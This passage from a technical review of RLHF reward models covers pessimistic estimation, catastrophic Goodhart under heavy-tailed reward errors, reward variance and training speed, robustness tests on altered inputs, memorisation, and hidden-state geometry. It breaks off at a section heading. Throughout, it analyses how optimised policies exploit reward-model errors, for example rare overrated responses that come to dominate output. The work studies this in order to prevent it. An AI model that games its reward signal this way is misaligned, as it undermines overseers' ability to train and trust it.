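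Minimising the Bradley-Terry loss amounts to maximum likelihood estimation. With d features and n comparisons, the error in the estimated weights shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n). But Zhu and colleagues' measure of this error depends on the data, because it counts an error along a direction of feature space only to the extent that the compared responses differed along it. In the earlier example with two features, quality and length, every pair differed by (1, 1). Such data determine the sum of the two weights but not their difference, so the measured error can go to zero while the weights remain wrong.

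This gap can hurt a policy that picks the top-scoring response. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible responses in which the policy's expected reward is at least 0.1 below that of the best response, however many comparisons the reward model is trained on. A simpler case shows how this can happen. Suppose a bad answer appears in only one comparison, against an answer that is one point better. A Bradley-Terry labeler will prefer the bad answer 27% of the time. When that happens, maximum likelihood raises the bad answer's score as high as the limit on the weights allows, because no other comparison lowers it. The policy then always picks the bad answer, even if many more comparisons are added among the other answers.

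Their remedy, the pessimistic maximum-likelihood estimator, keeps every set of weights that is reasonably consistent with the data. It scores each policy with the weights least favourable to that policy, then picks the policy with the highest score. In the earlier example of quality and length, if the comparisons have fixed the sum of the two weights at 1 and the weight vector can be no longer than 1, each weight can be anything from 0 to 1. The good short answer, with features (2, 1), then scores between 1 and 2, and the bad long answer, with features (0, 6), scores between 0 and 6. The pessimistic method picks the good answer because its lowest possible score is 1, compared with 0 for the bad answer, whereas the shortest weight vector picks the bad one.

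The theorem guarantees that the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), multiplied by a coefficient for how well the comparisons cover the best policy's responses. The data needn't cover bad responses, because pessimism lowers the estimated reward of anything unfamiliar. If the data don't cover the best policy, the same guarantee holds relative to any other policy they cover. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, apart from a constant factor, no method can improve on this rate for every problem with a given level of coverage. However, pessimism can rank a decent familiar answer above an excellent unfamiliar one. Comparing more responses whose feature differences the data cover poorly reduces this problem, which gives a theoretical reason for the fresh comparisons that OpenAI collected during training. More data bring diminishing returns, though. For a simplified model with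 normally distributed rewards, *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that both the KL budget and the logarithm of the number of comparisons limit the achievable gain.

The KL penalty in ordinary RLHF is a crude form of pessimism, and Zhu and colleagues see their analysis as a justification for it. However, it penalises responses for being rare under the reference policy and ignores how uncertain their scores are. If a brilliant answer and a misjudged one are equally rare at the start and become equally common, they receive the same penalty.

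It is unclear how much of this applies to neural reward models. The paper acknowledges that its algorithm may not be directly implementable for them and suggests heuristic substitutes. More seriously, the proof assumes that some set of weights on the known features gives the true reward. A trained network's hidden state may omit whatever distinguishes a good unfamiliar answer from a bad one, in which case there might be no plausible weights that score answers correctly. The failure theorem proves that bad cases exist but does not estimate how common they are.

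### When the KL penalty gives no protection

The three-class example had one large error of fixed size. Kwa and colleagues ask what happens if errors of any size can occur. The answer depends on how quickly the probability of an extreme score falls as the score grows. A distribution is heavy-tailed if this probability shrinks more slowly than every exponential, as when the chance of exceeding x is 1/x³. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, the probability shrinks at least exponentially fast.

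If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a policy can achieve any mean proxy reward with almost no KL divergence. The proof raises the total probability of all responses that score above some threshold t to c/t, which adds at least about c to the mean. Suppose the chance of exceeding x is 1/x³, with c = 10 and t = 10,000. The probability of these responses then goes from one in a trillion to one in a thousand, and the mean reward rises by at least 10, while the KL divergence is 0.02 nats. With t at one million, the KL divergence for the same gain is about 0.0003 nats. With a light tail, where the chance of exceeding x is e^(−x), it stays near 10 nats however large t is. In the tilting formula, a heavy tail makes the total Z infinite for every β, so no optimal policy exists.

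When the heavy tail comes from errors in the reward model and true quality is light-tailed, some of these nearly unchanged policies have an enormous proxy reward but a gold reward no better than the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. But they also prove that if errors and quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then lowering β makes the mean gold reward grow without bound. The normal distributions considered earlier meet these conditions.

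Real reward models can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, because a model with a finite context has finitely many possible inputs and therefore a highest score. They could still behave as if they were heavy-tailed over the range that matters. Kwa and colleagues tested this on two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores, but a policy that wrote the best one 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in mean reward while adding 13 nats of KL divergence. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so a heavy tail could still exist elsewhere.

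The theorem for light-tailed errors also assumes that errors are independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues expect that real errors are not. They construct a case in which quality is normally distributed and the reward model is exact for very good and very bad responses but makes errors, averaging zero, on middling ones. Nearly all the extreme scores then belong to middling responses, so selecting for ever higher scores gives only a bounded improvement. In the three-class example, all rewards are bounded and therefore light-tailed, yet the gold reward falls below its starting value because the one large overestimate is for the worst class of response.

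Capping the scores removes a heavy tail. In the three-class example, a cap of 3 brings the gold reward at β = 1 to 0.23, almost the same as with a perfect reward model. The cap works in this example because no deserved score exceeds 3. Kwa and colleagues warn that where true rewards can be extreme, as in stock trading, a cap would make the policy ignore the largest gains and losses.

The catastrophic theorem shows that certain policies exist, but not that training will find them. The paper suggests that, when β is fixed, reward and KL divergence are more likely to grow together during training, which leaves room for real improvement. It raises greater concern about methods that hold the KL divergence at a target value. Once the mean proxy reward is large, a policy trained this way may raise it further by making rare exploits more extreme and letting the quality of its other responses decline.

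### Accurate scores that barely differ

So far the danger has been a score that is too high. The other form of reward model collapse, in which scores crowd together, slows training down even if their order is perfect. The reason lies in the gradient. Suppose the policy has a separate adjustable parameter (a logit) for each response to a prompt. The gradient of the mean reward with respect to the logit of response y is

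π(y) · (r(y) − mean reward)

If two answers are equally likely and score 2 and 1, their gradients are 0.25 and −0.25. If they score 0.44 and 0.40, as in the earlier example of crowding, their gradients are 0.01 and −0.01. The answers are ranked in the same order, but the gradients are 25 times smaller. In general, the gradient's length is at most the standard deviation of the scores over the policy's responses.

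*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a gradient made weak by low reward variance also grows slowly, because the higher derivatives of the objective vanish along with the first. The time needed to raise the mean proxy or gold reward by a given amount is at least of the order of the reward variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises this minimum tenfold. The variance in the theorem is an average over the training prompts, so a reward model that gives similar scores to different responses on a few unfamiliar prompts need not slow the whole run, though the policy will learn little from those prompts directly.

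A reward model's accuracy does not determine how much its scores vary across the policy's responses. For a policy with one logit per response, Razin and colleagues construct a perfectly accurate reward model that makes training arbitrarily slow, because it gives nearly equal scores to every response the policy is likely to produce. They also construct one that ranks almost every pair wrongly but raises the gold reward quickly, because it scores a single excellent response far above the rest. For best-of-n sampling, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. They also prove that which of two reward models works better can depend on the starting policy, because the variance depends on which responses that policy tends to produce.

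In their experiments, the researchers used a larger reward model, ArmoRM, to supply the gold reward and Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, as the policy. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from an existing data set, and made a sixth by compressing the gold scores without changing their order. They put all scores on a common scale because multiplying scores by a constant would change their variance.

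The sixth model was 100% accurate and had a reward variance of 0.11, while the other five had variances of 0.31 to 0.63. Those five were 59% to 66% accurate on the policy's own responses, yet they increased the gold reward significantly faster. Across the six reward models, the gain in gold reward after one pass through the prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The second correlation is negative partly because the authors deliberately included an accurate model with low variance, and they say that the relation can differ for other sets of reward models. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

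For the first couple of passes, training on one of the learned reward models raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward directly. With longer training, however, the gold reward levelled off sooner under a learned reward model than under direct training, and could fall. More accurate reward models still tended to reach a given gold reward at a lower KL divergence, meaning that the policy had to move less.

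These theorems assume exact gradients and very small steps, and the comparisons between reward models also assume a separate logit for each response. In a real language model, responses share parameters, so learning from one prompt can change the answers to another. The experiments suggest that the effect survives these differences, at least over the first few passes. They also show that high variance alone doesn't make a reward model good. Of the four public reward models compared, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every starting policy and produced the largest gain in proxy reward, but it was too inaccurate for this to bring a higher gold reward. The same thing happens in the three-class example, where the misjudged answers make up one response in 10,000 at the start but already account for about a tenth of the reward variance.

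## Tests of fixed reward models on unfamiliar inputs

The simplest way to measure how often reward models misjudge new text is to freeze a trained model, change its inputs and count how often it still gives the higher score to the response that people preferred. A good reward model is right only about 70% of the time on familiar human comparisons, so a fall of ten percentage points halves its advantage over random guessing.

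### Translated and scrambled summaries

In an early test of this kind, LeVine and colleagues at the data company Scale AI used a public OpenAssistant reward model whose training data included Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons of summaries. They machine-translated the posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, and averaged the results over the three languages.

They also measured calibration error. To compute it, they sorted the predictions into ten bins by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more predictions.

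| Posts | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the posts lowered accuracy by 2 points, while translating the summaries lowered it by 6.6. One reason may be that a strange post shifts the scores of both summaries equally, so the shift cancels out. Another may be that the reward model made little use of the post, in which case its scores couldn't reflect whether a summary was faithful to the post. Even when the researchers turned the posts into random words, accuracy fell less than they had expected.

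If the reward model was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error, which is about 87% for the English pairs, 86% for the translated summaries and 81% for the translated posts. On that assumption, the model became less accurate but hardly less confident on translated summaries, and its calibration improved on translated posts only because its confidence fell further than its accuracy.

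A later survey misattributes the 65.7% figure. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy fell from 72.3% to 65.69% when researchers replaced certain words in the responses with random ones. In the original paper, 65.7% is the accuracy on translated summaries. LeVine and colleagues tested random words in a separate experiment, where they inserted, deleted or replaced words at increasing rates. The mistake makes little difference to the size of the effect, since the paper notes that translation did about as much harm as altering 15% of the words.

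In that second experiment, when LeVine and colleagues altered a few words in the summaries, the reward model's accuracy dropped faster than its confidence, so its calibration became worse. When they altered most of the words, its confidence dropped too, and its calibration became better than on the original text. However, these heavily altered summaries have no clear order of quality, and they acknowledge that the original labels may no longer apply. The lightly altered summaries are more worrying because the model became less accurate on them without becoming correspondingly less confident.

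The researchers also tried to detect unfamiliar text from the scores alone, assuming that familiar text scores higher. Given one familiar pair and one pair with translated summaries, their measure correctly identified the translated pair about 73% of the time. For translated posts, the figure was 63%. Bradley-Terry training doesn't guarantee that familiar text scores higher, because it doesn't fix the overall level of the scores.

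The study covers one reward model and one task. Some of the lost accuracy may come from errors that machine translation introduced into the summaries.

### Training on one data set and testing on another

A more realistic test uses comparisons that other people collected for their own purposes. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) used three data sets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They trained each reward model on one data set and tested it on the other two in the same category.

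Their main interest was weak-to-strong training, in which a small model labels the data for a larger one. This imitates a future in which people supervise systems more capable than themselves. For comparison, they also trained the larger models on the data sets' original labels. These are the results for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters trained on the original helpfulness labels:

| Training data | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
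|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

The model trained on HelpSteer3 scored 18.4 points lower when tested on Anthropic Helpful. But a model trained on Anthropic Helpful reached only 72.6% there, so 6.7 of those points reflect a harder or noisier test. The other 11.7 come from training on different data. Averaged over all the data sets and two model families, the loss from training on different data was 5.2 points.

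Ordinary weak-to-strong training with weak labels added another 1.2 points to the average loss on unfamiliar data sets. The Llama model that learned from weak HelpSteer3 labels scored 75.7% on HelpSteer3 but only 54.4% on Anthropic Helpful. Always choosing the longer response would have scored higher on Anthropic Helpful, at 59%, and come within about two points of the model trained on the original HelpSteer3 labels.

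It is hard to tell how much of the loss is due to the reward models themselves. Preferred responses average 56 tokens in Anthropic Helpful and 389 in HelpSteer3. The labels were also collected differently. People chose between two responses for Anthropic Helpful, several annotators gave graded preferences for HelpSteer3, and GPT-4 rated the responses in UltraFeedback. Some of the apparent errors may therefore reflect disagreements between labelers about what makes an answer helpful, and no single reward model could match conflicting labels. Le and colleagues call this combination of differences a compound shift and say that their experiments can't separate its parts. Separating them would require the same labelers to judge responses from the different datasets.

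The researchers avoided some of the loss by adding a penalty for moving the network's hidden states away from those of a frozen copy of the pretrained model. For the Llama model with weak HelpSteer3 labels, this raised accuracy on Anthropic Helpful from 54.4% to 61.2% and on UltraFeedback from 68.7% to 71.8%. Accuracy on HelpSteer3 also rose by about two points. Fine-tuning on a single data set therefore seems to damage general features that the network already had. The penalty didn't always work, though. A Qwen model trained the same way scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful, below the 59.4% of the small model that had supplied its labels.

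### What reward models memorise

Poor transfer between data sets raises the question of what reward models learn from a data set in the first place. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, investigated this with counterfactual memorisation, which compares reward models that trained on a given pair with reward models that did not:

memorisation = (average probability of the labeler's choice when the pair is in the training data) − (average probability when it is not)

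If the first average is 0.95 and the second is 0.40, the memorisation score is 0.55, and the models usually get the pair right only if they have trained on it. If the averages are 0.95 and 0.93, the score is 0.02, and the models could have worked out the answer from other pairs.

The researchers used two data sets, PRISM and COMMUNITY. PRISM contains 57,900 pairs of responses from 21 language models. COMMUNITY contains 137,000 pairs, and both responses in a pair come from the same model. The researchers trained 25 copies of a Llama reward model with 1 billion parameters on different subsets of each data set, so that each pair was in 20 subsets and absent from 5. They also labelled each response with 84 features, such as its length, its politeness and whether it complied with the request, and tested which features predicted memorisation.

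They found that the reward models memorised the obvious pairs, whereas ideally a reward model would learn general rules for those and memorise only the difficult ones. The stronger the labeler's preference, the better the models did on pairs they had trained on, but a stronger preference helped very little on pairs they had not trained on. The models had not learned what made the strong-preference pairs easy for people. For PRISM, the result may partly follow from the training method, because the researchers used the strength of each preference in the loss. They did not do this for COMMUNITY, however, and the strength of preference was a dominant predictor there too.

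The models also memorised peculiarities of each data set. In PRISM, the most important feature was which language model wrote each response. The reward models learned to favour the style of the models that people usually liked, and they did badly on new pairs in which a usually unpopular model gave the better answer. This shortcut works within PRISM but helps little in RLHF, where the reward model compares responses from a single policy. In COMMUNITY, the models did worse on unseen pairs from people with at most a secondary education. The researchers found no difference between these people and the others in English proficiency or choice of topics. Almost all of them had joined in a second round of recruitment, so the reward models seem to have learned something about how the data set was built.

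The reward models also made errors by relying on simple cues. On unseen pairs, they tended to favour the longer or more complex response and the one that complied with the request. They usually got pairs that broke this pattern right only after training on them. In PRISM, the pairs with the highest memorisation scores often had very short preferred answers, sometimes a single word. On text far from the training data, the models have no memorised exceptions to draw on, so a long, compliant answer may score well whatever its quality.

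Verhoeven and colleagues acknowledge that these results are correlations. The features explained 33% to 39% of the variation in memorisation. The estimates are noisy because each pair had only five held-out models. A smaller set of runs with a larger Llama model led to the same conclusions.

### Small edits and automated searches

If a reward model relies on surface cues, changing only the surface of a text should change its judgements. *reWordBench* (2025) tests this by altering the pairs in RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models. The alterations include adding typos, deleting a word, adding a random web address at the end, and converting the text to speech and back. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) lists some of them.

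For a reward model with standard training, accuracy on reasoning questions fell from 86.6% to 65.9%. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by only 4.9 points, while the other changes lowered it by 21.9 on average. This fits with Razin and colleagues' much simpler test, in which reward models with a scalar head ranked paraphrases perfectly. New wording by itself may be less of a problem than odd-looking text. *reWordBench* also compares seven reward models with a scalar output, and the most accurate one on the original pairs lost its lead under 18 of the 28 alterations.

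A list of edits made in advance can only reveal weaknesses that someone thought to test. *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) describes a method called REFORM, which instead uses the reward model to look for its own errors. Broadly, a language model writes responses that are clearly good or clearly bad, and the reward model's scores steer the writing towards responses that it scores wrongly.

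In tests on Mistral 7B reward models trained on two safety data sets, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and PKU BeaverTails, REFORM found both bad responses with high scores and good responses with low scores. Random edits, and prompts that asked for changes to particular attributes, also found bad responses with high scores, but mostly failed to find good responses with low scores. A reward model's errors thus depend partly on the individual model, and a generic list of edits will miss some of them.

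The researchers then corrected the misjudged examples, which they had generated from 5% of the training pairs, and retrained the reward models with them. On average, the new reward models lost less accuracy when test responses contained padding, repetition or misspellings, but they did slightly worse with capital letters. On unaltered pairs, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on Anthropic's data and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails. Each test used 512 pairs, which gives a standard error of about 2 points, so either drop could be due to chance. Pathmanathan and Huang don't claim that the retrained models are robust in general, because there are too many possible variants to search.

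### Training against shortcuts

Another approach, *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), reduces the influence of training pairs that seem to teach shortcuts. It uses simple rules to produce plainer versions of each preferred response, with the same content but less formatting or padding. During training, it checks how much the preferred response's lead over the rejected one changes.

Suppose a well-formatted answer scores 0.9 points above the rejected response, and a plain version of it scores 0.2 above. The difference of 0.7 is the pair's sensitivity, and the pair's weight in the Bradley-Terry loss falls from 1 to 0.3. If the plain version scores below the rejected response, the sensitivity gets an extra penalty. No weight falls below 0.1, so every pair still has some influence.

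RM-Bench is a benchmark about subtle errors and style. In its Hard pairs, surface appearance is a poor guide to quality. Qwen3 reward models trained on HelpSteer3 were more accurate on these pairs with DynaCF than with ordinary Bradley-Terry training. DynaCF raised accuracy from 41.3% to 50.0% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on the Easy pairs hardly changed.

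The smaller model originally scored below chance, which suggests that style was misleading it. DynaCF removed much of this influence, but with a score of 50%, the model still couldn't tell which answer was better. Gains on RewardBench 2 were also modest, at 2.6 points for the smaller model and 0.1 for the larger. This may be because the plainer versions remove the same sort of cues that RM-Bench tests.

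Calculating the weights only once, before training, lowered the smaller model's score on the Hard pairs to 38.5%, because the network hadn't yet learned the shortcuts that the sensitivity check was meant to detect. The check also measures changes in absolute points, and Bradley-Terry training tends to make all scores larger over time. A pair's sensitivity can therefore rise even if the model's relative reliance on formatting stays the same.

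### Whether unfamiliar scores spread out or crowd together

A fall in accuracy does not show whether a reward model's collapse took the form of crowding or misranking. The evidence on which form is more common seems contradictory at first.

In their survey, Liu, Xu and colleagues describe an experiment by Lou and colleagues that tested a reward model on multiplications of large random numbers, which were unlikely to appear in its training data. According to the survey, the scores were inaccurate and varied much more than scores on familiar text. *reWordBench* also found that some edits to the inputs changed the scores drastically even when accuracy did not drop much.

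The scores of scrambled summaries did move closer together, but this is poor evidence of collapse. LeVine and colleagues calculated confidence from the difference between two scores, so the gap must have shrunk when confidence fell. A confidence of 87% corresponds to a gap of about 1.9 points, and 55% to a gap of 0.2. But two summaries that consist mostly of random words are about equally bad, and a good reward model should score them about equally. Translated summaries still differed in quality, and on these confidence appears to have stayed high while accuracy fell, which looks more like misranking than scores crowding together.

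Both patterns can occur together. Suppose the two answers to one unfamiliar prompt score 5.1 and 5.0, and the answers to another score −4.9 and −5.0. The scores differ by about 10 points between prompts but by only 0.1 within each pair, which is too small a gap to teach a policy much about quality. A wide spread across a whole test set therefore does not rule out crowding. To detect it, researchers need to measure the gaps between answers to the same prompt, using answers that people agree differ in quality.

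### What benchmark accuracy predicts

Engineers often choose a reward model by its score on a public benchmark. Liu, Miao and colleagues compared their models with three public reward models from 2024 on several of these benchmarks:

| Reward model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench, all pairs | RM-Bench, Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8 | 75.8 | 67.3 | 54.9 |
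| URM-Llama-3.1-8B | 92.9 | 73.9 | 70.0 | 53.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 92.5 | 73.1 | 70.1 | 46.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, Bradley-Terry | 86.9 | 67.9 | 72.2 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 87.5 | 68.0 | 74.2 | 54.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, Bradley-Terry | 83.2 | 63.5 | 69.0 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 85.5 | 66.1 | 73.1 | 50.0 |

All seven models scored 18 to 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. Unfamiliar prompts may explain part of this gap. Verhoeven and colleagues cite a marked drop in accuracy on RewardBench 2 after its creators removed prompts similar to those in training data. The benchmarks also differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure only the effect of unfamiliar prompts.

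The choice of benchmark also affects which model looks best. The 27-billion-parameter Skywork model leads on RewardBench, with a score of 93.8, but comes last overall on RM-Bench. It scores 91.9% on RM-Bench's safety questions, but its scores of 54.7% on mathematics and 53.2% on code are close to guessing. Someone training a policy to write code would therefore learn little from the model's RewardBench score.

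Even a benchmark on the right subject may not predict how good the resulting policy will be. Liu, Xu and colleagues conclude that a reward model's accuracy may not match its performance in best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. Razin and colleagues' comparison of six reward models supports this for reinforcement learning. In a small example from Pathmanathan and Huang, the retrained reward model was 1.7 points less accurate on BeaverTails, but the policy trained on it with PPO gave answers that Google's Gemini rated slightly less harmful.

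Accuracy seems to predict best-of-n results better when the test responses resemble the candidates. When Le and colleagues used their reward models to choose among four responses from UltraFeedback, the models trained with methods that gave higher accuracy on pairs also chose the best response more often. Their hidden-state penalty raised this rate by an average of 2.2 percentage points over ordinary weak-to-strong training. However, the pairs and the groups of four came from the same data set, so these results provide little evidence about responses that a policy might learn to write later.

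A reward model that transfers poorly can still be useful for training. The survey describes work by Sun and colleagues on process reward models, which score each step of a solution. Reward models trained only on easier mathematics problems still helped policies solve harder ones. A policy trained with them reached 34.0% accuracy, compared with 31.4% for one trained on worked solutions to the full set of problems.

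A more basic limitation of all these tests is that someone chose the text before the policy was trained. In the earlier example with three kinds of answer, a misjudged kind that began as one response in 10,000 came to dominate the optimised policy's output. A test set of 512 ordinary pairs, the size Pathmanathan and Huang used, has only about a 10% chance of containing at least one such response.

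A larger test set would contain more rare responses, but the ones that matter depend on the reward model, because an optimiser searches for whatever that particular model overrates. REFORM's search is closer to an optimiser's because it follows the reward model's own scores. But retraining on the errors it finds produces a different reward model, which may have new errors. People could instead judge the trained policy's responses, which would reveal the errors it had exploited, but they can do this only after the policy has been trained.

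## Studies of the hidden states behind the scores

Tests on unfamiliar text measure how often a reward model fails, but they don't identify which part of it is at fault. The scalar head may be too simple to predict quality from the hidden state, the hidden states may represent unfamiliar text badly, or the loss may shape both in a way that doesn't generalise. Researchers have tried to separate these possibilities by measuring hidden states and by changing how the network learns them. Much of the evidence comes from remedies that raised accuracy, but an improvement alone doesn't identify the cause, because a change meant to control one property of the hidden states usually alters others too.

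### How Bradley-Terry training stretches the hidden states

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, start from the geometry of the score. Leaving out the constant b, it is the product of three quantities:

r(x, y) = |w| · |h(x, y)| · cos ψ

The score is |w| |h| cos ψ, where |w| is the length of the head's weight vector, |h| is the length of the hidden state, and ψ is the angle between them. With |w| = 1, |h| = 10 and a cosine of 0.2, the score is 2. A hidden state twice as long in the same direction scores 4. Unfamiliar text with an unusually long hidden state can therefore get an extreme score, even if the hidden state's direction is ordinary.

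In reward models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, the head's length was near 1 both before and after training. It changed little because the gradient on the head stayed small. The gradient's length is (1 − p) · |h⁺ − h⁻|, where p is again the predicted probability of the labeler's choice. Early in training, the two hidden states in a pair are close together. Later they are far apart, but by then 1 − p is small.

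A head can change direction without changing length, but these heads probably turned very little. The models with 3 billion parameters trained at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, and one pass through the 51,200 training pairs took 400 steps. If the optimiser was Adam, which moves each weight by roughly the learning rate per step, a weight could change by about 0.001 in one pass, while a typical starting weight in a head of 2,048 numbers is about 0.02. The head would then stay close to its random starting point, and nearly all the learning would happen in the hidden states.

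Hong and colleagues found large changes in the hidden states of two 3-billion-parameter models. The distance between the chosen and rejected hidden states grew throughout training and varied more and more from pair to pair, with a long tail of very large distances. Theory predicts that scores grow when the hidden states are fixed. In these models, training could also change the hidden states, so the growth in scores came from them.

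From this they infer that Bradley-Terry training spreads out the lengths of the hidden states, and that this spread is a major cause of failure on new text. The first claim does not follow from the geometry alone. The loss rewards distance along the head's direction, which the network can produce by changing lengths, angles or both. For example, two hidden states of length 10 at an angle of 60 degrees are 10 apart. If they turn to point in opposite directions, they are 20 apart, and both still have length 10. The spread of lengths therefore has to be measured, and its link to failure needs separate evidence.

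### Accuracy under four conditions

Hong and colleagues looked for that link by training reward models on UltraFeedback, which contains four responses to each prompt, drawn from a pool of 17 language models. The training data included two of the four responses to each training prompt. ArmoRM, the reward model that Razin and colleagues also used as a gold standard, labelled every pair, so disagreement between human labellers doesn't limit the accuracy the models can reach.

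The researchers then tested the reward models under four conditions:

- The familiar condition used the other two responses to each training prompt.
- The new-prompt condition used prompts held out of training, with responses from the same 17 models.
- The new-model condition used the training prompts, with responses from four other language models.
- The last condition combined the held-out prompts with the four other models.

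For the last three conditions, the paper reports Kendall's τ, which is the number of correctly ordered pairs minus the number of wrongly ordered ones, divided by the total. If there are no ties, the accuracy is (1 + τ)/2. Converted in this way, these are the results for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters under five training losses:

| Training loss | Familiar | New prompts | New responding models | Both new |
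|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 81.3% | 80.8% | 75.6% | 75.3% |
| Hinge | 81.1% | 80.5% | 75.8% | 75.7% |
| Normalised scores | 77.9% | 77.9% | 72.5% | 72.4% |
| Bradley-Terry with separate pushes | 80.3% | 80.1% | 74.7% | 74.7% |
| Bradley-Terry with zero-sum penalty | 81.3% | 81.0% | 76.2% | 76.0% |

The Bradley-Terry model loses half a point on new prompts and almost six points on responses from new models. LeVine and colleagues likewise found that shifts in responses do more harm than shifts in prompts. Some of the larger drop may come from harder comparisons, though. The original models range from Alpaca-7B to GPT-4, while the four new ones are all fairly small and may write answers of more similar quality.

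The other losses were meant to test the explanation. Once the preferred response's score leads by a set margin, the hinge loss no longer rewards widening the gap. It did slightly better than Bradley-Terry on responses from new models and slightly worse on responses from familiar ones. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, it did slightly worse in every case.

The loss with separate pushes adds a term that drives each chosen score above zero and each rejected score below zero. Hong and colleagues expected this term to widen the spread of hidden-state lengths and so reduce accuracy, and accuracy did fall. But the term also changes the task, because a good answer that loses to a better one now has to score below zero. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, a classifier trained on single responses in a similar way generally did better than Bradley-Terry, so when such a term does harm remains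 unclear.

The result of normalising the scores is the hardest to reconcile with the hypothesis. This loss divides the lead by √(r₁² + r₂²), where r₁ and r₂ are the pair's two scores, so multiplying both scores by the same factor doesn't change the loss. If growth in scale were the main problem, this should have helped, yet it gave the worst accuracy in every condition. Hong and colleagues conclude that the length of the hidden state carries useful information and that a softer constraint works better. The division may also have reduced accuracy in other ways, because it makes the loss depend on the level of the scores and keeps the predicted probability from exceeding σ(√2), about 0.80.

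### The zero-sum penalty

Their own remedy adds one term to the Bradley-Terry loss:

penalty = λ · (average of all scores in the batch)²

With 128 pairs in a batch, the average covers 256 scores, and the penalty is zero when those scores sum to zero. Eisenstein and colleagues had applied a similar penalty to each pair separately, so the batch version constrains the scores less.

The paper explains the penalty with the wrong gradient. Differentiating the formula gives the same push for every score in the batch, in proportion to the batch average, so large scores of opposite sign cancel out, as they do under Eisenstein and colleagues' penalty. The paper's gradient pushes each score towards zero in proportion to that score's own size, which would restrain the outliers. That gradient belongs to a penalty on the average of the *squared* scores.

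With randomly drawn batches, the penalty on average pulls the overall mean score towards zero and very weakly discourages differences in score level between prompts, with a weight of λ/128. It does not limit the score gap within a pair, which the Bradley-Terry loss keeps widening.

Even so, the lengths of the hidden states became less spread out in the 3-billion-parameter models, and they stayed in a similar range under all four conditions. The penalty therefore affected the spread of lengths, as the hypothesis requires, but through a different mechanism from the one proposed. It also changed the level of the scores, and the experiments don't separate the two effects. Penalizing the spread of lengths directly would be a better test, but none of the five losses does this.

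The penalty improved accuracy only slightly in the smallest models. In the table above, it recovered about a tenth of the accuracy that the Llama model lost on responses from new models. It added no more than 0.1 points in any condition for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Hong and colleagues report that the advantage grew with model size.

They also trained a Llama reward model with 8 billion parameters on 80,000 preference pairs from Skywork. For comparison, they used the reward model that Skywork had released rather than training their own without the penalty. These are the results on RM-Bench, the benchmark about subtle errors and style:

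| Penalty weight λ | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Skywork's model) | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

The penalty did not change overall accuracy. It raised accuracy on pairs where style is misleading and lowered it on pairs where style is helpful, which suggests that the reward model relied less on style but was no better at recognising quality. This can still be worthwhile, because the benchmark's creators, cited by Hong and colleagues, found that accuracy on the Hard pairs predicted the quality of trained policies best, while accuracy on the Easy pairs hardly predicted it. The different training recipes probably matter little here, because the model with the weakest penalty scored almost the same as Skywork's.

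Another measurement is the effective rank of the hidden states, which roughly counts the directions over which they spread. For Skywork's model it was 23.3 on the training data and 33.8 on RM-Bench. For the model with the penalty it was 33.5 on the training data and 33.6 on RM-Bench. Hong and colleagues take the jump in Skywork's model as a sign of overfitting. But the two models have almost the same value on RM-Bench, the unfamiliar text, so this measure doesn't explain why they rank that text differently.

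### Policies trained with the zero-sum penalty

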